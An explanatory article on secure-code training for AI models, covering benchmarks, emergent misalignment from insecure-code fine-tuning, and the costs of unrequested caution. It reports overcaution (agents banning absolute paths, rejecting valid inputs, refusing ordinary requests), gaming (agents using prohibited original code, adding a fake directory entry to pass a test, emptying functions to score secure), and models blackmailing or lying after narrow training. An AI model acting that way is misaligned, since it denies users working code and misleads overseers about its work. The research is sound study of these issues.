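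Better tests haven't yet clearly increased the share of working code that is secure. In the AuraForge study, researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on another model's successful solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its secure pass rate on SusVibes rose from 2.1% to 4.8% when they selected the solutions with the developers' tests, and to 5.9% when they used the new tests. But the secure share of working code was about 22% with the developers' tests and 21% with the new ones. The new tests allowed a larger training set, and the model trained on it mainly wrote more working code.

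An agent can also pass a good test without working out the protection itself. In 16% of 5,174 SusVibes runs where agents had network access and the project's history, they looked up and used the original code, although their instructions prohibited it. A reward based only on tests would encourage this. Both teams restricted access to the original code.

### Weakness classes absent from training

SusVibes and BaxBench are a cleaner test of SecureVibe because the agent wasn't trained on their tasks. Some of those tasks also involve classes of weakness that never appeared in its training data.

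| Tasks with new weakness classes | Version | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Original | 20.5% | 7.7% | 38% |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Rewards | 33.3% | 15.4% | 46% |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | Self-teaching | 38.5% | 19.2% | 50% |
| *BaxBench*, 140 tasks | Original | 31.4% | 10.7% | 34% |
| *BaxBench*, 140 tasks | Rewards | 39.3% | 17.9% | 45% |
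| *BaxBench*, 140 tasks | Self-teaching | 40.0% | 13.6% | 34% |

On SusVibes, self-teaching raised the number of secure solutions from 6 to 15, a statistically significant increase. About five of the nine extra solutions would be expected from the increase in working code alone, if the share of working code that was secure had stayed the same. On BaxBench, rewards raised the number of secure solutions from 15 to 25, while self-teaching improved the code's functionality but didn't change the share that was secure. A different method did better on each benchmark, so a developer who picks one may not get the larger gain.

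"New" here means only that the exact CWE number was missing from the training data. The three new classes on *BaxBench* are log injection, exhausting a server's resources, and accepting dangerous file uploads. Wang and colleagues note that dangerous uploads resemble path traversal, which the training covered. Seven of the SusVibes tasks involve both a new class and one from the training data. The results are good evidence that the agent learned more than a fixed list of repairs, but they don't show how it would handle vulnerabilities unrelated to its training.

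The training didn't reduce the agent's general programming ability. The original model solved 60.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems not chosen for security. The trained agent solved 65.0% after the supervised stage, 63.4% after rewards and 64.7% after self-teaching. The researchers attribute part of this gain to security planning and testing. But the agent had also studied more than a thousand successful coding sessions by a much larger model, which could have made it a better programmer even if the tasks hadn't involved security.

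## Does training on code security change a model's wider character?

Some of what SecureVibe's agent learned in training carried over to new weakness classes. It might have learned a broader skill, such as working out how someone could attack a program. Or it might have become more protective of the people who rely on its work, in which case the change should also appear outside coding tasks.

A disposition is a tendency that appears across very different situations, while a learned pattern appears only in situations that resemble the training examples. Here, a model "cares" about users' safety if it has a disposition to protect them, whether or not it feels anything.

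A model that hashes passwords in a sign-up form may have a protective disposition, or it may have only learned specific secure coding practices. The difference could show when a school volunteer asks how to share a spreadsheet of children's addresses and allergies so that parents can open it without logging in. A protective model would warn that anyone who has the link can read the file, while a model that has only learned to hash passwords and use parameterised queries might just list the steps.

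Many chat models would probably give the spreadsheet warning even without secure-code training, so researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training to show it had any effect.

### Models trained to hide flaws from users

Much of the evidence comes from training models to write insecure code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave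 worse in many other areas.

How often it happened depended on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% for eight questions that the original researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better estimate of how the model behaved in general.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets:

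| Training set | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Broad misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure set shows that not all fine-tuning on code has this effect. The educational set has the same answers as the insecure set and differs only in the requests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention matters, because slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program looks malicious, while giving the same code to a teacher who asked for it looks helpful.

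*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational set still wrote insecure code at rates similar to models trained on the insecure set. This counts against the possibility that the educational set had less effect because a model needs little training to write insecure code on request. The models trained on it learned the coding habit without most of the wider misbehaviour, which is good evidence that a model can learn a pattern in its code without the matching disposition.

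The separation wasn't complete, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained the later model GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions. When they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, even though they also specified in the prompt that the answer wouldn't contain deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned. So an innocent reason in the training requests can confine the misbehaviour to similar contexts without removing it.

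Mixing in good data can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. Good behaviour might depend on context in the same way, so a model could be careful whenever a prompt looks like a programming task but careless with the school's spreadsheet.

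### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Later experiments confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but many models resisted it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, running each experiment twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. The misbehaviour also tended to appear late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had already learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average, which is further evidence that the coding habit and the wider change are separate.

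The best-supported explanation involves the characters a model learns to imitate from its training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who were unconnected with SecureVibe, studied GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into components, called features, that people can try to interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters and was active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned models.

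On this account, a malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give a user bad code, so training on bad code strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more general version of the argument, in which a model learns many characters from text and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

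OpenAI's later study *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with helpful answers. Restoring the most important of these features brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct.

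*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that earlier training produced. Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly fit this explanation, because models that started out better aligned declined more. But erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

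Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice. The reward is a single number and doesn't describe a character, which suggests that the model already had a suitable character to draw on. The result doesn't show that ordinary training on the functional tests discussed earlier corrupts a model's character, because this reward favoured bad answers and those tests neither reward nor penalise insecure code.

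### Secure code may not have the opposite effect

Training on secure code is much less likely to bring out a protective character in a model's wider behaviour than training on insecure code is to bring out a malicious one. Deliberately giving a user flawed code is unusual, and few characters other than a malicious one would do it every time. A helpful assistant should write secure code anyway, and an indifferent but competent programmer would write it too, so examples of secure code are weaker evidence of any particular character.

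The control model trained on secure code doesn't show a benefit either. The original GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the test questions, so training on secure code had little room to improve its score. Schreiber and Goldstein note that this training makes alignment slightly worse, as fine-tuning on any narrow subject can.

The closest thing to a positive result comes from Wang and colleagues, who took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 training steps, only 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Secure-code training therefore changed behaviour outside programming, but it did so by reversing recent damage from the same kind of task in a model that had originally behaved well, which is very different from making an undamaged model more protective.

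Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after the same number of steps. But by the end of the experiment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Good behaviour can spread from narrow training under other conditions. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests involving either harassment or illegal acts. It then handled other kinds of harmful request better, including some that the researchers had filtered out of its training. But this model had plenty of room to improve, and it was learning to respond safely to requests that were themselves harmful. When someone asks for a sign-up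 form, the request is harmless and the model has to notice the danger itself.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found a similar effect in a more realistic setting at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

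This is the strongest evidence that a narrow set of good examples can have broad effects, including on programming. But avoiding cheating isn't the same as writing secure code. The researchers also designed the training conversations around competing values and uncertain facts, so that a good answer required judgement about the user's situation. Training on pairs of secure and insecure programs doesn't have to require that judgement, because a model can learn to prefer a parameterised query without it.

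### Training on reasons and distant cases

Anthropic has tested more directly which kinds of training example carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then measured how often each copy acted unethically in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

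| Additional training | Amount of text | Share of tests with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with that reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

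Showing the model the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little, but adding reasons to the answers helped much more. The advice data never put the model itself in a situation where it had to act, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

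The quality of the reasoning was crucial here too. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, almost as often as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. With a large, carefully constructed set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

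Much of the secure-code training in the previous two sections resembles the dilemmas in which the model simply does the right thing. Its examples show secure programs for tasks much like those in the tests. LPO and PurpCode add explanations, but these mainly cover how a weakness arises and which rule applies, rather than why an unsuspecting user deserves protection. If Kutasov and colleagues' results extend to programming, such training should improve code more than character. This is an extrapolation, because they tested blackmail and sabotage.

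The effect of fine-tuning examples may also depend on what a model learned beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. One model might therefore learn to protect users from the same secure programs that lead another only to follow a coding standard.

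Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The advice data shows that broader transfer is possible, but developers can't assume it will happen.

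### Does better character make code safer?

Training a model's general character could in principle make its code more secure without any programming examples. Few studies seem to have tested this directly. The repair experiment by Wang and colleagues is one of the few that measured both general behaviour and coding, and training on correct health advice restored the model's general behaviour more fully than its coding.

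A good starting character doesn't reliably protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on texts about well-behaved AIs improved a model's ordinary behaviour. But the model still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, as did models without that pretraining.

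Comparing Claude models gives some indirect evidence that better general character is not enough to produce secure code. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report much better behaviour in those models. But on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes, the share of working code that was secure was almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4, which predates the change, and Opus 4.6, which came after it.

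These two models differ in much besides character training, including size, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Later Claude models did much better, and character training may have contributed. Perhaps Opus 4.6 was willing to protect users but didn't recognise the dangers in these tasks.

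## What does unrequested caution cost, and how much is right?

A model that tries to protect people can still get in their way. Suppose someone asks for a sign-up page and the model takes security seriously. A bug in the extra code might break the page. The page might reject short passwords that its owner wanted to allow. The program will probably be longer, with more to read and maintain. The model might ask several questions before it starts, finish with a long list of warnings, or refuse to write the page at all.

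Researchers have measured broken code far more thoroughly than the other costs, because functional tests count it automatically.

### Guidance that breaks working code

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of making an agent more careful on SusVibes, using Claude Sonnet 4. The baseline already included a general security reminder. In one version, the agent read a list of every weakness class in the benchmark, picked those that seemed relevant to its task, and wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, the prompt named the weakness class that the task tests. The last two columns are calculated from the pass rates.

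| Guidance | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Working but insecure, share of all tasks | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the tested weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% | 27% |

When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it produced 13 fewer working solutions across the 186 tasks, but five more that both worked and were secure. For some tasks it had solved securely under the general reminder, its new solution didn't work. A few of these would probably have failed on a second attempt anyway, because an agent's answers vary, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused on security and neglected functional requirements and edge cases.

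The agent was also bad at guessing which dangers mattered. It picked an average of 7.2 weakness classes per task, although most tasks test only one. About nine in ten of its picks were not the tested class, and it often missed the tested class altogether. Some of the extra picks may have been real risks that the benchmark doesn't test, but each one gave the agent another reason to add a check.

A newer model shows a similar pattern. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 short tasks, five times each. When the prompt asked the agent to check that its code behaved as specified, 94.2% of the programs worked and 86.7% were also secure. When it asked for functional and secure code, 88.8% worked and 87.9% were also secure.

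Al Mamun and Uddin describe this as exchanging functionality for security. With the security prompt, about 13 fewer programs worked. The number that worked but were insecure fell from about 18 to two, while the number that worked and were secure rose by three. The exchange could be a good one even though the secure pass rate hardly moved, because people usually notice a broken program and ask again but may put an insecure one online.

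That argument is weaker when the program fails only occasionally. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's tasks, a function had to store values in the header of a web response. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model given descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses, wrote a function that correctly blocked the characters that would let an attacker add header lines. But the function accepted only a single code for the visitor's preferred languages and rejected an ordinary list, so a developer who tried it with one language would see nothing wrong.

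### Training that damages programming skill

Changing a model's parameters can do more harm than changing its prompt, because it may also worsen performance on tasks with no security risk. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for model editing, which adjusts a small part of a model directly instead of retraining it. (They are not the team that tested agents in insecure repositories.) They edited six models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, then tested security with CodeQL and general programming with HumanEval.

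DINM, the method with the largest average security gain, identifies neurons associated with the topic and shifts their parameters. With the least randomness in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it raised the share that CodeQL classified as secure from 68.6% to 81.2%, but cut the HumanEval score from 38.1% to 24.0%. With the most randomness, the HumanEval score fell from 31.9% to 12.6%.

HumanEval's small programming puzzles seldom involve security risks, so excessive caution is unlikely to have caused this loss. The editing probably disturbed parameters that the model also needs for ordinary programming, as Sun and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, users still give up some programming performance in exchange for more secure code.

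A gentler editing method, UltraEdit, left Llama's HumanEval score at 38.9% but raised its security score to only 71.9%. On DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the same method cut the HumanEval score from 46.7% to 31.1%, so its effect on coding ability can vary by model.

The researchers then developed SafeEdit, which follows UltraEdit with ordinary coding practice and penalises changes to the parameters that UltraEdit edited. HumanEval scores rose above the original model's in seven of eight models, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 82.7% to 74.1%. The seven gains don't show that the security edits left coding ability unharmed, because the practice would probably have improved those models without any editing. On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeEdit's security score was only two points above the original's. Still, on a benchmark that tests the same programs for both correctness and security, the secure pass rate rose for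 all eight models, by 5% to 20% of its original value.

Other results are also evidence against a fixed tradeoff between security and functionality. SecureVibe's agent got better at general coding after its security training. *DeepGuard* (2026), which describes another training method for secure code, reports functional scores often close to the original model's and higher secure pass rates than SVEN's. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Sonnet 5.5 descriptions of possible weaknesses, its functional pass rate on 119 tasks rose from 84.7% to 89.6%, but the same descriptions cut Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 76.5% to 65.4%. A stronger model may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't fit the task, though two models are too few to establish that.

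### A directory listing that lists nothing

One task in Al Mamun and Uddin's study shows how a safe program can fail. The model has to write a Python function that takes a directory's name and uses the system command `ls -l` to return a detailed list of its contents, or an empty string if the command fails. The function is open to command injection if it joins the name to the command and passes the whole line to the system's command interpreter, because part of the name could then run as a second command.

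The researchers gave this task to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with a prompt that a tool had optimised by adding worked examples of secure code. One resulting program uses `os.path.isabs(path)` to check for absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and returns an empty string for any it finds. So an ordinary request for `/tmp/reports` returns nothing, even if the directory exists and the user may read it. Other attempts allowed only directories inside the current one. All five attempts passed the security test, but only one passed the functional test.

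Banning absolute paths makes sense in a program that should share only one folder. This task doesn't specify such a folder, so the model enforced a limit nobody had asked for. Command injection depends on how the program passes the path to the system, so the ban doesn't protect against it. All the worked examples in the optimised prompt were in C, and the researchers think such examples may transfer poorly to other languages.

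The better version runs the command like this:

`subprocess.run(["ls", "-l", dir_path], ...)`

The directory's name is a separate item in the list and no command interpreter reads it, so it can't become a second command. The function still accepts every directory the specification allows. All five attempts with this approach were safe and did what the task asked.

SecGent, the system that produced them, looks up five descriptions of weaknesses that might apply to a task and tells the model to address them without changing the required behaviour. Before any code exists, a model writes one functional test and one security test, which the coding model doesn't see when it writes the program. If the program fails either test, the model gets up to two attempts to repair it, and SecGent keeps a repair only if it improves one test's result without worsening the other's.

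In 71 cases, a repair turned a program that had failed the benchmark into one that passed both its functional and security tests. In 66 of them, the original program hadn't worked. So the functional test was mainly useful for fixing broken code, some of it broken by overly strict checks, while the security test guarded against repairs that removed a protection.

SecGent's tests can be wrong. In another attempt at the directory listing, Google's Gemma 4 wrote a correct program, but the functional test expected the list to include the directory's own name. The model then changed the program to add a made-up entry with that name. This was one of 11 repairs that broke a working, secure program. The process also takes time, since SecGent may need two model calls to write tests and three to write and repair code for one program, in addition to the search for weaknesses.

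### Restrictions that no test counts

Functional tests can also exaggerate how often caution breaks code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha examined why code written with a list of security requirements failed more functional tests on *BaxBench*. In one run, the code written with the list failed six tasks that code written from a plain request had passed. Two failures were ordinary programming errors, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. In the other four, the program was stricter than the task required. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies.

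Whether these count as costs depends on what the user would have wanted. A public site should arguably refuse `pass1`, in which case the fault lies with the test. The login program from the same run is harder to defend. It rejected any request containing an unexpected field, so when the test sent the user's name along with a correct email address and password, the program returned the code for a failed login. A developer seeing that reply would probably look for a mistake in the password check.

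Farinha recalculated the results of the two agent runs with test values that follow published standards. In both runs, the requirements had originally led to fewer secure working programs than the plain request. With the new values, they led to more in one run and the same number in the other. He designed this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only a rough indication that the tests caused part of the apparent loss.

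The requirements also led to many additions that no test measured. Of 28 programs in the first run, 16 limited how often visitors could make requests or how much of the server's resources they could use, 25 limited the length of text fields, 21 switched off the automatic documentation for other programmers, and five locked accounts after failed logins. None of the 28 programs written from plain requests did any of these. Limiting requests could protect a busy site, but switching off the documentation could annoy a developer who relied on it. The benchmark measures neither effect, so it can't show whether users of these programs would be better or worse off.

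### How evaluations hide broken code

The fine-tuning and preference-training studies described earlier tested security and function on separate tasks. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Position*, an AAAI symposium paper, and cite SVEN as an example. SVEN scored 71.91% on security, but only 29.14% when other researchers also required the code to work.

Some of the programs behind the 43-point drop would have failed with the original model too, so the drop doesn't measure the loss caused by SVEN's training. Measuring that loss requires the original model's score on the same combined test. The two figures do show that a security score is a poor guide to the share of answers that someone could use.

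Tessa and colleagues hypothesize that a model could raise its security score by writing empty functions. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) had already found an example in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. An older DeepSeek model wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. With CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model towards secure code as it writes, the same model produced only the import lines and the function's name.

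Dai and colleagues tested four methods, including SVEN and SafeCoder, on more than 2,000 tasks, and checked each program for both security and function. They looked closely at 183 cases in which a DeepSeek program went from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken. In about 78% of these, the method had removed the code related to the vulnerability. A few of the other answers were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

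On one of the two benchmarks, the methods also broke an average of 42% of the programs that had been both working and secure. This is the clearest measurement of wasted protection, since these programs had no detected flaw to remove. However, most of the models were small and old, and the damage probably reflected a general loss of skill as well as misplaced caution.

The choice of analyser can also hide drawbacks. CodeQL rated nearly all the code secure, even the code from the original models, so its scores could show almost no improvement. Two other analysers gave scores about 25 points lower for most models. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of 42 programs by hand and found 21 vulnerable, of which CodeQL had caught two. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model used as a judge, flagged all 42, half of them wrongly.

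A second study by Tessa's team, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), combined several analysers with functional tests. Static analysers had rated between 65% and 98% of the code secure, but only 3% to 13% was both secure and functional under the combined check. Between 37% and 60% of the answers didn't work, and the analysers tended to count those as secure. The combined check may be too strict, because a false alarm from any one analyser fails a program.

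Comparing costs between methods is harder still, because researchers rarely use the same tests. According to Tessa and colleagues, SVEN's security score comes from 60 scenarios checked with CodeQL. The score for PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until an analyser stops finding flaws, comes from different data and analysers. CodeGuard+ uses 91 prompts and another combination of analysers. An 80% score on one of these tests doesn't represent the same level of security as 80% on another, and the scores don't measure how much code each method broke.

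### Protect, explain, ask, warn or decline

A model that notices a security risk can add protection, with or without telling the user. It can also ask the user before writing any code, write the insecure version with a warning, or decline the request.

A model can add a protection without mentioning it when the program still behaves the same for everyone who uses it properly, as when it passes a directory's name as a separate argument. This takes none of the user's time. But the model should mention a protection that changes what the program accepts. If it had done so in a sentence, the developer of the login program could have fixed the rejected field in a minute.

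Asking first makes sense when only the user knows the answer and a wrong guess would be hard to undo. One example is whether a customer may see another customer's orders. The *SWE-chat* sessions showed that agents seldom ask. A question about hash functions, though, wouldn't help a user who has never heard of them.

Writing the insecure version with a warning follows the user's request most literally, but it often fails in practice. Deng and colleagues recreated the conditions in which AI agents had introduced 70 real vulnerabilities, and ran newer agents on the same requests. In 434 of 1,680 runs, the agent introduced the flaw again. In 90 of those runs, it had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or recommendation instead of a fix. The repository experiments by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues showed that agents rarely give even that much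 notice.

Some such comments went unheeded in the publicly deployed applications that Deng and colleagues studied. One application's login code had a note to add password verification later and "For now, just log them in," but nobody added the verification. Another application stored login credentials in the visitor's browser in an easily reversible encoding, with a comment that this was for a demo. The researchers attributed 174 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found, about 15%, to design choices suited to a demonstration, and another 50 to unfinished security work marked for later.

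These figures cover only applications that had already gone online, so they don't show how often a demo ends up in public use. They do show that calling a program a "demo" in a comment doesn't protect it once it is public. A warning in the agent's reply is better than one in a code comment, especially if it lists what must change before real people use the program.

A model that declines to write a program avoids the security risk, but leaves the user without the program. This seems to do the user no good when the request is ordinary and a safe version exists, as with the directory listing and the sign-up page. The studies above don't report how often models refuse such requests, so there is no good estimate of how much these refusals hurt users.

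Users can make the choice easier by saying what the code is for. Deng and colleagues found that asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 25.7% to 11.0%, although the prompt didn't mention security. Asking the agent to review its changes reduced it only to 23.8%. A more detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. The study measured only whether the flaw returned, so the production prompt may have had drawbacks it didn't detect.

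### Professional standards or the request as written

One argument for protecting people unasked is that users can't be expected to know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of salted hashes can't request them, just as someone who hires an electrician doesn't list the safety rules for wiring. Another is that the people who would suffer from a leaked password database are mostly absent from the conversation. A site's owner may be willing to risk their own data, but that doesn't settle whether they may risk their visitors' data.

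Following a request to the letter can produce bad results even when the request mentions security. In one project in Deng and colleagues' study, the agent was told to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, so that the key would be safe to publish with the code. The agent did so and exposed the key. The owner evidently wanted the key to stay secret, and a competent programmer would have said that a Caesar cipher couldn't keep it secret.

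The case for staying within the request is that the user knows things the model doesn't. They may be writing a test, working behind another system that already checks the input, or building something they need for only an afternoon. Every restriction the model adds is a guess about that situation, and the SusVibes agent mostly guessed wrong about which weaknesses were relevant. Someone also has to read the extra code, and people whose programs are full of features they didn't ask for may stop reading carefully or switch the protections off.

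The arguments for and against unrequested caution are both strong, but they apply to different kinds of protection. Much of the evidence against caution involves programs that reject things they should accept, or that no longer do their job. But protections that a legitimate user never notices, such as parameterised queries, provide much of the benefit. A model can reasonably add protections like these as part of doing the work properly, and let the person who asked for the code decide on anything that changes how the program behaves.

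Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. The constitution also describes how a highly ethical and competent professional would act in Claude's position. They would do careful work even if nobody will check it, but stay within the scope of what they were asked to do. They would point out a course of action that seems mistaken and respect the other person's final decision, but wouldn't harm third parties on that person's behalf. The constitution counts needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures too.

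The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, take much the same position. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and address what the user implies without overstepping. If a request is unclear, it should state its assumptions or ask a question when appropriate. Under both documents, the model must decide how to apply this to a particular program.

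### A throwaway script and a public sign-up page

Suppose someone wants a script that lists the contents of a folder whose name they type in, to run once on their own laptop. Command injection is barely a threat, because the only person who could exploit it can already run any command on that computer. But passing the name as a separate argument takes no more effort than inserting it into a shell command, and it also handles folder names with spaces correctly. The safer version therefore meets professional standards without going beyond the request.

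Almost any further caution would be a mistake. Banning absolute paths would stop the script from doing its job. Limiting how often it can run would protect nobody, and the user would need longer to answer a question about who might attack it than to read the script. If the user later wants to put the script on a website, the risks change, and the model should discuss them then.

For a public sign-up page, professional standards require much more. The model should hash the passwords properly and use parameterised queries, even if nobody mentions security. These protections also fit the request as written, because visitors can register and log in exactly as they would with the insecure version. The only drawback is a little extra code. A one-sentence note that the page stores hashed passwords would help whoever maintains it.

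The two views differ more over a minimum password length or a lock on accounts after repeated failures. These protect visitors but also change their experience, and a lock can keep out a customer who has forgotten which password they used. A model could sensibly set a moderate default and include a note telling the owner what it chose and where to change it. Owners who never think about the setting would still have the protection, and those who disagree could change it in about a minute.

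If it's unclear from the request whether the page is for a class exercise or a real service, hashing passwords is the better default, because it adds only a few unneeded lines of code to an exercise. A student can also say that the page is only a demo, whereas an owner who knows nothing about password storage has no reason to mention it.

The hardest case is an owner who explicitly asks the model to store readable passwords for a public site, perhaps to email them to people who forget. Complying would expose visitors to a risk they never agreed to. The owner's real aim is to let people back into their accounts, and a reset link does that without storing readable passwords. The model should explain this and offer to build the reset feature. If the owner still insists, the model is justified in declining that part and can write the rest of the page.
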